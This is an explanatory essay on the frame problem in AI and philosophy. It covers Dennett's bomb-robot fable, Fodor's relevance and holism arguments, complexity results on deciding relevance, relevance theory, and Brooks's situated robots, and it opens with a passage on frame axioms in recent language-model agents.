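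In this theory, every fact in the new state must have a cause. Under the law of inertia, a basic fact, such as a tool being registered, counts as its own cause if it was true before and is still true. If the fact has changed, some other law has to account for the change. Whether a tool is ready for use is a derived fact, so it is derived again in each state and never carried over. Ji adds actions that change the theory itself. For example, an agent that has to compute 23 × 17 may start without a calculator. Loading the calculator module adds a multiplication action and its laws, and unloading the module removes them. Ji gives conditions under which adding a module leaves existing behaviour intact, and shows that unloading and reloading a module need not restore the earlier state. He compared the theory's predictions with recorded tool calls and component changes in three working harnesses,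 DeepSeek Harness, Pi and OpenHands.

Some recent agents also use frame axioms written in plain English. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), a language model predicts what an agent will observe after an action, and its prompt can include a section headed "Frame Axioms and Persistence Rules". The model must not predict a change to any property that the rules list as unaffected by the action. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the system generates such rules itself. When a prediction turns out wrong, for instance about whether a fridge is open and what is in it, a separate call to a language model turns the error into a rule. Each rule starts with a score of 1, which rises when later observations support the rule and falls when they contradict it. The system leaves a rule out of the prompt once its score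 falls to zero or below.

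## Why is it hard to know what is relevant?

A solution to the logical frame problem lets an agent answer questions correctly but doesn't help it choose which questions to ask. Reiter's regression, for example, can establish whether a given fluent holds after a series of actions, but somebody has to pick the fluent first. In a small system, the programmer picks it or the program checks every fluent. Neither is possible for an agent that knows as much as a person does.

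In *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler (2008) poses the relevance problem for "non-magical systems", so a solution has to describe a mechanism. Dennett compares philosophers who stop short of a mechanism to someone who explains a stage trick by saying that the magician only appears to saw the lady in half.

### A teacup and a spoon

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. The robot stores its knowledge as sentences, including ones about the cup's location, the room's temperature, the position of the robot's arms, the date and the teapot's colour. After taking the cup, the robot has to replace the sentence about the cup's location, which is now false. The temperature and the teapot's colour have not changed. But if a spoon was lying in the cup, the robot also has to revise the spoon's location, although it never touched the spoon.

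The difficulty is in finding the fact that the spoon was in the cup. If the database contains that fact, the kind of causal law that moves a cushion along with its chair will also move the spoon along with the cup. A robot with fifty sentences in its database can check all of them after every movement, but one with ten million can't do that each time it turns a motor. It also can't rule out whole kinds of facts in advance, because hardly any kind is always safe to skip. For example, the positions of the plates seem safe to skip when the robot moves the cup, but not if the plates were leaning on it.

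What matters also depends on the goal. If the robot is making tea, the important result is that it can now fill the cup from the teapot, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the important result is that the patch of shelf under the cup is now exposed. The movement and its effects are the same in both cases, so a complete and correct description of the effects would include both results without indicating which one matters.

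A programmer could write a separate list of relevant facts for each goal, but the lists would have exceptions too. For example, a crack in a cup matters for making tea but not for cleaning the cupboard, unless there might be splinters on the shelf.

### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* opens with a fable about a robot called R1. Its designers let it learn that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the room and the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon, and works out that an action called PULLOUT(Wagon, Room, t) will get the battery out. It pulls the wagon out before the bomb goes off, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but fails to use that fact to work out that pulling out the wagon will bring the bomb along.

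The designers conclude that a robot must also work out the side effects of its plans, so they build R1D1, the "robot-deducer". R1D1 forms the same plan and starts deducing its consequences. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels, when the bomb explodes. R1D1's logic is sound and both conclusions are true, but it could draw endless others like them. The rules of deduction determine which conclusions are valid, but not which ones to draw first.

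The last robot, R2D1, labels implications as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. The designers find it sitting outside the room and shout at it to do something. It replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found irrelevant, and the bomb goes off. Labelling saves no time if the robot has to derive each implication before labelling it.

Dennett supports this with the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's remark that if a programmer adds axioms about relevance, the system can still prove all the useless theorems, and can now also prove that they are useless. This is because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that new axioms never remove old theorems. A non-monotonic logic can withdraw a conclusion that turns out to be wrong, but R1D1's conclusion about the walls is right, and the problem is that R1D1 spends time on it.

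More accurate knowledge wouldn't have saved R1D1 either. Dennett imagines that it knows the correct probability of every effect it could detect. The wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864, there will be no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997. The robot needs the last of these facts but can't identify it by its probability, because the absence of elephants is even more certain.

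The designers also can't fix the problem by telling the robot that bombs on wagons are always relevant. As Gryz points out, if the battery had been on the floor, the robot could have picked it up and left, and what was on the wagon wouldn't have mattered. If it had been −100°C outside the room, the cold would have frozen the bomb and made R1's plan safe, so the most important fact would have been the outside temperature, which no robot in the story considers.

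Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, object that the design of Dennett's robot, R2D1, is absurd because it explicitly considers each irrelevant implication before deciding to ignore it. This is a fair criticism of R2D1. The fable depends on the assumption that a system has to examine a fact in order to dismiss it, but it gives no reason to think that every possible design works like this, and Dennett doesn't claim that every design does. He wants a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", and admits that he has no idea how to build one.

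He does suggest how to recognise one. Someone who makes a turkey sandwich at midnight doesn't think about poison or glue. But they would act differently if told that the turkey was poisoned, and they would be surprised to find the beer glass glued to the shelf. Their behaviour is sensitive to a huge number of facts that they never consciously consider.

### Sleeping dogs and Hamlet

Most symbolic AI programs handle the teacup with some version of what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program updates the data describing what has changed and ignores the rest. STRIPS, with its add and delete lists, works this way. The teacup robot would update the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard and spend no time on the teapot. If R1D1 had used this strategy, it would never have considered the walls.

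The drawback is that the robot can repeat R1's mistake. Its goal doesn't involve a spoon, so it doesn't look for one, and if there was a spoon in the cup, its database is now wrong. The programmer can add a rule that the contents of a container move with it, but a saucer stuck to the bottom of the cup needs another rule. Critics say that the "let sleeping dogs lie" strategy presupposes knowledge the robot lacks, because the robot must be able to tell which facts it can safely leave alone. In STRIPS, the programmer has already decided this by writing the lists.

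The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and described the frame problem as the same problem from an engineer's point of view. The robot can safely assume that the rest of the world is unchanged only after it has found everything its action changed. Once it has revised its beliefs about the cup, the cupboard and the spoon, it should stop if nothing else needs revising. But to establish that, it would have to carry out the search that the assumption was meant to avoid.

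McDermott replied that people don't meet this standard either. A novice chess player may have all the information needed to see that a move loses the queen and still make the move. If people get by without a guarantee that they have thought of everything, it is unreasonable to demand one from a robot.

This resolves Hamlet's problem if the problem is a demand for certainty. Fodor replied that human fallibility doesn't explain where to draw the line. Suppose two robots each consider only three facts before acting. One picks its facts at random, and the other picks the bomb, the wagon and the battery. Both are fallible and stop quickly, but only the second is likely to notice the danger. Human fallibility explains why an agent may stop early, but not how it came to consider the right facts by then.

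### Fodor's argument from holism

Fodor thought the trouble went well beyond robots. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) proposed that some parts of the mind are modules but that thinking probably is not. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) compares a module to a special-purpose computer with its own private database. The module can use that database and current input from the senses, but nothing else the person knows. Fodor calls such a system informationally encapsulated.

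His main evidence comes from visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer than the other, and it still looks longer after we have measured both. What we know about the lines doesn't affect how we see them. Reflexes are similar. You blink if a friend's finger comes close enough to your eye and fast enough, even if you are certain the friend would never poke you.

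A module hardly has a relevance problem, because its structure limits what it can consult. Fodor argued that belief fixation, the process of settling what to believe, is informationally unencapsulated, meaning that it has no such limit. For example, whether a friend will answer the telephone can depend on last night's storm or a daughter's wedding. Reasoning by analogy is the extreme case, since it connects subjects that nobody had thought were related.

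Over several books, Fodor built this into an argument against the view that thinking is computation. It can be set out as follows:

1. Belief fixation is informationally unencapsulated: any belief may turn out to bear on any other.
2. Whether one belief bears on another, and how strongly, depends on the whole system of beliefs.
3. Computation is local: each step responds only to the form of the symbols in front of it.
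4. A local process can therefore take account of the whole system only by going through all of it, and the system is far too large for that.
5. People nonetheless settle their beliefs quickly and reasonably well.
6. So computation cannot explain how people settle their beliefs.

Ludwig and Schneider (2008) explain the claim that computation is local in terms of intrinsic syntactic properties, which a symbol has in itself and not through its relations to other symbols. A program can detect that the sentence "The wedding is today" contains the word "wedding", whatever other sentences are stored. But the sentence matters to the telephone call only because of other beliefs: that the bride is the friend's daughter, that parents usually go to their children's weddings, and that people at weddings aren't at home. If we delete the belief that the bride is the friend's daughter, the wedding no longer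 matters to the call, although the sentence about it is unchanged.

Fodor wrote in 1983 that cognitive science had made roughly no progress on thought and belief fixation, and that modules were perhaps the only mental systems we could seriously hope to understand. By 2000, in a passage that Shanahan and Baars quote, he was calling the question of what model of the mind to try next "a mystery, not just a problem".

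The wedding example makes it hard to deny that any belief may turn out to matter. But that possibility doesn't mean that all our beliefs matter on any one occasion, or that we have to consult them all to find the few that do.

The claim about the *whole* system of beliefs is more doubtful, since three further beliefs were enough to make the wedding relevant. Fodor brought in the whole system by analogy with science, where researchers judge a hypothesis partly by how well it fits with everything else they accept. Steven Pinker, replying in *So how does the mind work*, objects that this compares one person's common sense with what the scientific community has accomplished over millennia. Someone who looks at the clouds and decides to take an umbrella is doing something much more modest. The philosophers Tim Fuller and Richard Samuels also questioned the analogy. *Fodor on global cognition and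 scientific inference* defends it against them, but concludes that everyday thinking resembles scientific inference in a somewhat different way than Fodor described.

The argument depends mostly on the step from locality to an impossibly long search. That step would be sound if an agent had to be certain that it had missed nothing, but the fifth premise claims only that people do reasonably well, and an agent might do that by consulting a small, well-chosen part of what it knows. Shanahan and Baars attack the same step, arguing that Fodor never shows that an unencapsulated process must take too long. Pinker adds that Fodor's target is a mind built like a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that handles one symbol at a time, and that the mind could be computational without having that architecture.

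So the argument makes clear that a computational explanation of thinking has to show how the small part comes to be well chosen, but it doesn't prove that such an explanation is impossible.

### The regress of contexts

An agent might decide what is relevant by recognizing what kind of situation it is in. In the 1970s, Minsky proposed that an agent should store stereotyped situations, which he called "frames" (the name is unrelated to McCarthy and Hayes's frames). Roger Schank proposed a similar idea called "scripts". An agent in a familiar kind of situation would automatically pay attention to the features that usually matter there and assume that everything else was normal.

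Dennett thought that this method works well as long as events stay close to the program's stereotype. When they depart too far from it, the program usually can't recover, and somebody has to add the new case by hand. In his view, the method tries to solve in advance the frame problems that an agent is likely to meet.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, raised a more basic objection. Before an agent can use a script, it has to recognise which situation it is in. If it can recognise the situation "only in terms of features selected as relevant", and selecting those features requires a still broader context, the programmer faces what Dreyfus called a regress of contexts.

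Suppose the teacup robot has a rule to ignore the exposed shelf when it is making tea. To apply the rule, it needs to recognise that it is making tea, so the programmer tells it to check whether the kettle is on. But people also boil water to scrub cupboards. A boiling kettle is a sign of tea only if nobody is cleaning, so the robot also needs a way to recognise cleaning. Gryz's example is a picture of a face, in which we can recognise two dots as eyes only if we have already recognised the face around them.

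This argument depends on the word "only". If the robot can recognise some situations from cues that need no further interpretation, the regress stops there. A person saying "please make some tea" might be one such cue, and a smoke alarm another. The example of the face is also weaker than it seems, because someone can recognise the eyes and the face together, with each making the other more plausible. The argument doesn't show that either must come first.

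A supporter of classical AI can therefore bet that the regress ends somewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics replied that classical AI had succeeded only in narrow areas such as chess, where the designers know in advance everything that could be relevant, while people cope with an open-ended and changing set of situations. This is a better objection than the regress, but it is an empirical prediction that nobody will manage to write down enough cues and rules for ordinary life, and only trying can settle it. Dreyfus blamed the assumption that intelligent behaviour has to be guided by internal representations.

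### Fridgeons

The sleeping dog strategy seems reasonable because most actions leave most things unchanged. Fodor asked what "most things" means, and he made up a property to show the difficulty. A particle is a *fridgeon* only while Fodor's fridge is switched on. When he switches it off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon. If being a fridgeon counts as a property like any other, switching off a fridge changes an astronomical number of facts.

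This is easy to handle in logic. One formula is enough:

Fridgeon(x, s) ↔ Particle(x) ∧ On(Fridge, s)

A program that contains this formula can update the single fact about the fridge and derive the rest when it needs to. Fodor's point concerns the justification for the law of inertia. We are supposed to be entitled to the law because most properties persist, but whether most properties persist depends on which predicates we count. (A predicate is a term for a property, such as "red" or "fridgeon".)

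Nelson Goodman had raised a parallel puzzle about induction, the kind of reasoning that extends past observations to new cases. Before some future time t, an object is *grue* if it is green, and after t, it is grue if it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far was green and, since t hasn't arrived, also grue. If we conclude that all emeralds are green, we expect green emeralds after t, but if we conclude that all emeralds are grue, we expect blue ones. The observations fit both conclusions equally well, so our preference for the first must come from our choice of predicates.

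The order of definition doesn't establish which predicates are the proper ones. The definition of "fridgeon" mentions a fridge, but this doesn't show that the predicate is artificial, because we could also start with fridgeons and define the fridge as being on whenever there are any. Goodman similarly observed that someone who started with "grue" and a companion term could define "green" in terms of those two.

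Gryz has a better reply, which is that ordinary properties can cause the same trouble. An elementary particle's location changes even more often than its being a fridgeon, and nobody considers location a strange property. We leave both properties out of our everyday reasoning because neither matters to anything we do. If this is right, choosing the right predicates is part of the relevance problem, and fridgeons are not a separate puzzle. The law of inertia then can't solve the relevance problem by itself, because it works well only after somebody has used a sense of relevance to choose the predicates.

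The resemblance to Goodman's puzzle led James Fetzer to argue in 1991 that the frame problem is just an instance of the problem of induction, since both concern how to justify expecting one future over another. Dennett had already rejected this idea, because the version of R1D1 with all the correct probabilities has no problem of induction left to solve but still fails to act on the bomb.

### The quarrel over the name

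By 1987 some AI researchers had lost patience with philosophers who used the name "frame problem" for larger questions. In a collection on the subject, Hayes wrote that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas," and McDermott titled his contribution *We've Been Framed: Or, Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem*.

The philosophers didn't agree on what the larger question was. According to Lormand, Dennett asks how an agent ignores what is obviously irrelevant, John Haugeland asks how it keeps track of important side effects without constantly checking for them, and Fodor asks how it avoids concepts like "fridgeon".

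McDermott suggested "the prediction problem" as a name for the general question of what will happen after an action, and McCarthy approved of the name in his *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*. The name doesn't fit the relevance problem very well, though, because R1D1 could predict as accurately as needed but failed by making irrelevant predictions first.

Philosophers mostly gave up their claim to the name "frame problem" but maintained that their question still needed an answer. Dennett wrote that AI deserved credit for discovering the problem, not blame for it, because anyone who believes that minds are physical has to explain how they find what matters. Shanahan and Baars accept that the philosophers' problem only slightly resembles the original one, but still consider it interesting and well defined.

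McDermott and Hayes had the better case about what the term "frame problem" means. Their problem was different from Fodor's, and logicians later solved it without answering him. But the solution would have been little help to R1. Even with a correct successor state axiom for every fluent in the room, R1 could have proved that pulling the wagon through the door would bring the battery out, and then pulled it without checking whether the bomb would come out too.

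## Is the difficulty one of computing time?

R1D1 ran out of time, so it might seem to have needed only a faster computer. Fodor's claim that a person has far too many beliefs to search encourages this reading. The philosopher Peter Carruthers was more hopeful about a solution, but he agreed that any process with access to all those beliefs would face a combinatorial explosion. Shanahan and Baars reply that a large amount of data does not by itself make a problem intractable.

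### A billion beliefs or fifty

Computer scientists judge a task by how the number of steps it takes, T(n), grows with the size of the input, n. The task is tractable if T(n) grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². It is intractable if T(n) grows like 2ⁿ, so that each additional item doubles the work. A task can therefore be tractable even when n is very large.

Suppose an agent has a billion beliefs in alphabetical order and needs to find one of them. It compares the belief it is looking for with the one in the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. About 30 comparisons are enough, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. Doubling the list to two billion beliefs adds only one comparison. Shanahan and Baars use this kind of search as an example, along with internet search engines, which take a fraction of a second to find every page that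 contains certain words.

Now suppose the agent has only 50 beliefs but must find which of them matter *jointly*. The wedding mattered to the telephone call only in combination with three other beliefs, so an agent that tested its beliefs one at a time would have missed it. Fifty beliefs have 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about 10¹⁵. At a million subsets per second, testing them all would take about 36 years, and a 51st belief would double the time.

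This is the explosion Carruthers had in mind, but it happens only if the agent has to test every subset. If it never needs to combine more than four beliefs, 50 beliefs give about 250,000 combinations, which take a quarter of a second to test. Shanahan and Baars therefore reasonably complain that Carruthers never specifies which process is supposed to explode. But their criterion is too loose. With a million beliefs, testing every combination of up to four would take over a billion years, even though the task is tractable by the textbook definition. An agent with that many beliefs has to leave nearly all the combinations untested.

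### Explicit and implicit beliefs

An index can contain only what somebody has put into it. Shanahan and Baars distinguish explicit beliefs, which are easily accessible, from implicit ones, which are buried in the logical consequences of the explicit beliefs. R1 believed explicitly that the bomb was on the wagon, but believed only implicitly that its plan would bring the bomb out. Such consequences are endless, as R1D1 discovered, so no agent can work them all out in advance and add them to an index.

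Shanahan and Baars admit that an implicit belief might matter even though nothing about the explicit beliefs behind it indicates this. They set the difficulty aside because people also miss many consequences of what they believe, and the puzzle is how people ever find the ones that matter. They dismiss it a little too quickly, because beliefs about the side effects of a new plan are nearly always implicit. Still, an index would have helped R1. Looking up "wagon" would have returned the fact that the bomb was on it, and R1 could then have inferred in one step that moving the wagon would move the bomb too.

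The index works in this case because the plan already mentions the wagon. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shanahan grants that fast lookup doesn't settle the philosophers' question. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", but that doesn't explain how a thinker could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to the task. Likewise, a caller who looks up "telephone" in memory won't find the wedding. They would have to look up "wedding", which they have no reason to do unless they already suspect that it matters.

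### Proofs that exact relevance is hard

Some versions of the problem are intractable in the strict sense. *Relevancy in Problem Solving* (Kwisthout, 2012) considers a problem with many yes-or-no properties and a formula that is true of the situations that count as solutions. A property is relevant if, in at least one situation, changing it alone changes whether the formula is true. Kwisthout proves that deciding whether a given property is relevant is NP-complete. A proposed proof of relevance is therefore quick to check, but no method can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

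The proof is short. Take any formula ψ and ask whether it can be true at all, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Add a new property x and form the formula

φ = ψ ∧ x

If ψ can be true, then in any situation where it is, φ is true with x and false without it, so x is relevant. If ψ can never be true, φ is false with or without x, so x is irrelevant. A fast way to decide whether x is relevant would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether ψ can be true.

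Leaving out what doesn't matter can also make reasoning about explanations harder. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) describes a result about knowledge that consists of simple if-then rules. Deciding whether a proposition belongs to *some* explanation of an observation is tractable, but deciding whether it belongs to an explanation with no superfluous parts is NP-complete.

Exact belief revision is harder still. As *Incremental Recompilation of Knowledge* reports, Eiter and Gottlob showed in 1992 that, in all the approaches they studied, deciding what follows from a set of beliefs after a change is complete for complexity classes beyond NP. In the one favourable case they found, the task takes only polynomial time in several of the approaches if the beliefs and changes are in a restricted form called Horn formulas and the size of each change is limited. But the revised beliefs may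 no longer be Horn formulas, so the next change may not be so easy.

These results all concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is always exact and always fast, but not one that is fast on most of the cases an agent meets, or one that is usually right. Shanahan and Baars point out that programs often solve large NP-complete problems in reasonable time with heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work). Kwisthout also notes that he has no results about finding a nearly minimal set of properties.

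The worst case can also depend on a feature that everyday questions lack. Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2026), in *How Hard is it to Decide if a Fact is Relevant*, study databases, where a fact is relevant to a yes-or-no query if it belongs to some minimal set of facts that makes the answer yes. For the query "Does anyone in the address book have a child who is getting married today?", the relevant facts might be that Anna is Paul's daughter, that Paul is in the address book and that Anna's wedding is today. In general, deciding whether a fact is relevant in this sense is harder than answering the query. But if the query stays the same and only the database grows, the task is tractable, because a query with three conditions never needs more than three facts. Bienvenu and colleagues trace the extra difficulty to queries that use the same relation many times, such as a search for a long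 chain of acquaintances, which the wedding query does not do. However, someone must still give the program the query, and thinking to ask about weddings is already most of the work of determining what is relevant.

### When further thought isn't worth it

If exact answers take too long to compute, a sensible agent will accept ones that are good enough. In the 1950s, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued that real decision-makers have limited time and knowledge, an idea now known as bounded rationality. They can "satisfice", which means setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it instead of looking for the best one.

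The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made the point at which an agent stops thinking depend on the time that thinking takes. They treated a computation as an action that takes time and may or may not improve the agent's choice. According to Liu (1999) in *Rational Metareasoning*, they considered a computation not worth doing if the time it takes outweighs the gain or if it can't change what the agent will do.

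Suppose you are about to visit a friend, and the round trip takes an hour. You could first spend a minute thinking about whether the friend might be out. Let p be the chance that this minute turns up a good reason not to go, g the time you would then save, and c the time you spend thinking. The value of the minute's thought is

p × g − c

If p is 10 percent, this comes to 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5 minutes, so the thought is worth having. If it turns up nothing and another minute has only a 1 percent chance of doing better, the value is now 0.01 × 60 − 1 = −0.4 minutes, so it is better to stop thinking and leave. If you have to go anyway to return a key, p was zero from the start.

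By this standard, R1D1 should never have begun its proof about the wheels, since no result could have changed its plan. But it would have needed to know this before doing the proof. An agent that estimated p separately for every possible thought would have the same problem as R2D1, which sat outside the room with its list of things to ignore. Kwisthout likewise says that computing his own measure of expected relevance for every property would be a frame problem "in disguise". The agent therefore needs a way to estimate p that takes less computation.

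### Effect and effort

In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (1996), the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson deny that people are rational in the way Fodor supposes. Suppose you have invited Granny to dinner. You decide on osso buco because she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in it. You don't recall that she once said good veal was impossible to find. Your choice was reasonable, even though it ignored relevant evidence in your own memory. Sperber and Wilson think this is always so, and that nobody pays the "exorbitant price" of considering all the relevant evidence.

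They define relevance as a balance of benefit and cost. The benefit of a piece of information is its effect on what a person believes, and the cost is the mental effort of processing it. More effect makes information more relevant, and more effort makes it less so. Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, give the example of Mary, who dislikes most meat, is allergic to chicken, and rings her host to ask what is for dinner. The host could truthfully give any of three answers:

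- We are serving meat.
- We are serving chicken.
- Either we are serving chicken or 72 − 26 is not 46.

"We are serving chicken" is more relevant to Mary than "We are serving meat", because she can infer everything from it that she could from the vaguer answer, and also that she is allergic to the meal. It is also more relevant than the answer with the sum in it, which gives her the same information but requires her to do arithmetic first. Wilson and Sperber don't think people put numbers on effect or effort, since calculating them would itself take effort.

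Nobody can compare every combination of new information and memories to see which has the best balance, so Sperber and Wilson propose that the mind starts with whatever is easiest to notice and recall. This works well only if what comes easily tends to be relevant. Evolution and learning have made people quicker to notice sudden noises than constant ones, and their own children than other people's. Memory also groups facts that tend to matter together, so that seeing a snake brings back beliefs about snakes. On this account, the caller doesn't have to search for the wedding. Thinking of the friend brings to mind the friend's family and their recent news, which includes the wedding but not the price of tea.

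Sperber and Wilson also have an answer to Hamlet's problem. Several trains of thought usually compete for a person's attention. A train of thought that produces more and more effect gets more effort, and one that has stopped producing any loses out to the others after a grace period. This requires only some sensitivity to whether things are improving, much as a climber in fog can go uphill by feeling the slope. They admit that such a mind would pursue many useless thoughts for too long and abandon some promising ones too early.

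The account even deals with fridgeons. Nothing further follows from a particle's being a fridgeon, so inferring that it is one isn't worth the effort. But if you learn that food is in the fridge, you can infer that it will keep longer, which may affect what you cook.

The theory's weakest point is its account of mechanism. In *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance*, Dessalles (2011) complains that Sperber and Wilson don't explain how the mind performs these computations. He offers a more exact definition, in which a situation is relevant if it is simpler to describe than to bring about. A lottery draw of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 is relevant by this definition because it is as hard to produce as any other draw but much easier to describe. This explains well why people would tell each other about the draw, but it is less clear how it would help R1 find the bomb. Sperber and Wilson acknowledge that they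 have no theory of memory of their own, which is a large gap because their account works only if memory already has the right things close together.

### Who draws the boundary?

Fodor replied to McDermott that fallibility doesn't explain where to draw the line. The same reply applies to heuristics, since drawing the line well seems to require judging what is relevant. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, illustrates this with a rule to consider only the top three items on your grocery list, which is fast but useless unless the task involves groceries. Satisficing has the same problem, because an agent told to stop when the result is good enough still needs a way to set that standard and recognise when it has met it. Chow adds that the success of search engines and other programs doesn't solve the problem, since their programmers had already decided what was relevant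 to what.

Fodor also argued that an agent would need a further heuristic to choose its heuristic, and so on forever. Chow rejects this, arguing that a few simple features of a situation can trigger a heuristic automatically, or that the heuristic may be part of how the mind is built, in which case the agent never chooses it.

Chow attributes human success to people's knowledge being highly organised. If your bookcase is ordered by author and you want to read about Sherlock Holmes, you can go straight to Doyle. If the books are in no order, no search method will work nearly as well. Chow still concludes that people don't solve the problem of knowing what is relevant, because they never make sure that they have missed nothing. But he introduced it as the problem of how people consider *mostly* only what is relevant, and by that standard they often succeed. How their knowledge becomes so organised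 still needs explaining.

Evolution and learning can explain how an agent comes to notice relevant facts. An animal can be quick to notice looming objects because its ancestors noticed them and survived, even if none understood why they matter. Someone who has driven to an empty house on the day of a wedding is more likely to think of weddings next time. In both cases, past success and failure determine what counts as relevant, so the objection that somebody must first have judged relevance loses its force. This explanation is incomplete because it doesn't specify how a memory should change after a failure so that the right fact comes to mind in a new situation that only partly resembles the old one.

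A boundary that depends on experience will also be wrong where experience misleads. Kwisthout discusses a puzzle in which nine dots arranged in a square must be connected with three connected straight lines. People who know some geometry tend to treat the dots as points without width, which makes the puzzle impossible. The solution is to draw the lines at a slight slant, so they pass through the dots off-centre.

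He also retells the story of a graduate student in chemical engineering who tried to determine whether dominoes could cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. They can't, because each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour. The student worked on it for 18 hours and filled more than 60 pages of a notebook with mathematics, but never considered the colours of the squares.

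## Can an agent escape the problem by responding directly to its surroundings?

R1 and the teacup robot store descriptions of the world and reason from them. By the 1980s, some roboticists and philosophers suspected that these stored descriptions caused the frame problem. If a robot keeps no record of where the spoon is, it has no record that could become false when the cup moves. The robot can look for the spoon when it needs it.

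### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, began building robots on this principle in the mid-1980s. Most robots of the time worked in stages: they turned sensor data into a model of the room, planned with the model, and then moved. Brooks instead stacked simple layers of control, each running all the time and linking sensing to action. He called this the subsumption architecture. His robot Allen had three layers:

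- Avoid: move away from anything that the sonar detects nearby.
- Wander: pick a new random direction every ten seconds or so.
- Explore: look for a distant place and head for it.

A higher layer could override some of the signals in the layers below it but otherwise left them running. If someone stepped in front of Allen while it was exploring, the avoid layer steered it around them. The explore layer then measured how far the robot had travelled and corrected its course.

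Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, collected empty drinks cans from people's desks. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, and its arm pulled back once the hand had closed. A person could hold out a can and Herbert would take it, because the program didn't rely on a prediction that a can would be there. If someone removed a can while Herbert was reaching for it, the beam stayed unbroken and the hand stayed open. A STRIPS program would still have listed the can's old position as a fact.

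Herbert carried no facts over from one situation to the next, so it needed no frame axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the logical frame problem doesn't come up in the daily work of situated robotics, the field that grew out of Brooks's research.

Brooks was less extreme than his reputation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history that shares its title with his best-known paper, quotes his complaint that critics thought he rejected every kind of representation. He rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but allowed "partial models of the world".

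The approach also produced a successful product. Brooks co-founded iRobot, whose first Roomba vacuum cleaners, released in 2002, crossed the floor in spirals and random bounces without a map. A robot with no record of where it has been can't tell which parts of the floor it has missed. In 2015 the company released a Roomba that builds a map, which lets it clean in rows and return to where it stopped.

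Looking again works when the relevant fact is in view and the agent can undo a mistake. An agent can't learn about a wedding by looking at a telephone, and looking again wouldn't have been enough for R1. A robot in Brooks's style would have wasted no time on the colour of the walls, but it would have avoided pulling out the bomb only if someone had already built in a layer for bombs.

### Dreyfus and Freeman's attractors

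Dreyfus shared Brooks's distrust of inner descriptions but thought that Brooks's robots "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem. He objected that they respond only to "fixed isolable features of the environment, not to context or changing significance". For example, the beam between the fingers of Herbert's hand had the same effect whether a can, a pencil or a thumb broke it. When Brooks's group built the robot, they chose which features mattered, much as a STRIPS programmer does when writing the add and delete lists.

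Dreyfus took his own view from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Heidegger observed that people hear a motorcycle directly, rather than hearing a bare noise and then working out what it is. As Wheeler reconstructs the argument, classical AI starts from data without any significance, such as light intensities at the retina, and has to add rules to supply the significance. The regress of contexts begins with those rules. Dreyfus thought that a skilled person never has to add significance afterwards. In his view, someone who has learned their way around a city sees the streets differently and feels drawn to take certain turnings, rather than having stored up facts about the streets.

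This describes the experience but doesn't explain how a brain produces it. Wheeler compares the situation to a scientific crisis, in which researchers have little reason to abandon a troubled theory until someone offers a workable rival. Dreyfus took his candidate mechanism from the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who recorded electrical activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smells.

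Freeman described the brain in terms of attractors. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, towards which a system moves from any starting point nearby, as a ball rolls to the bottom of whichever valley it starts in. An equation much simpler than Freeman's models can illustrate this:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

Let x be an animal's response to a smell, with positive values for approaching it and negative values for ignoring it, and let h be the animal's hunger. When h is 0, there are attractors at x = 1 and x = −1. The animal ends up approaching a smell that pushes x to 0.1 and ignoring one that pushes x to −0.1. If h rises to 0.5, the attractor at −1 disappears, and x moves to about 1.2 from any starting point. The hungry animal approaches a smell it would otherwise have ignored, without retrieving the fact that it is hungry and judging whether that fact is relevant.

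According to Freeman, past experience has shaped many attractors in an animal's brain, and a sniff sends the brain's activity into one of them. He reported that when an animal learned to respond to a new odour, the activity patterns for all the other odours shifted too. Dreyfus thought experience could in this way change what stands out to an animal without the animal revising its beliefs one by one.

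The recordings are evidence that the patterns depend on what the animal has learned. They are weaker evidence that the brain works without representations, because a pattern that changes with experience could well count as stored information about smells. Attractors are also compatible with computation. In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores memories as attractors and recovers a whole memory from a fragment, and this network is easy to simulate on a computer.

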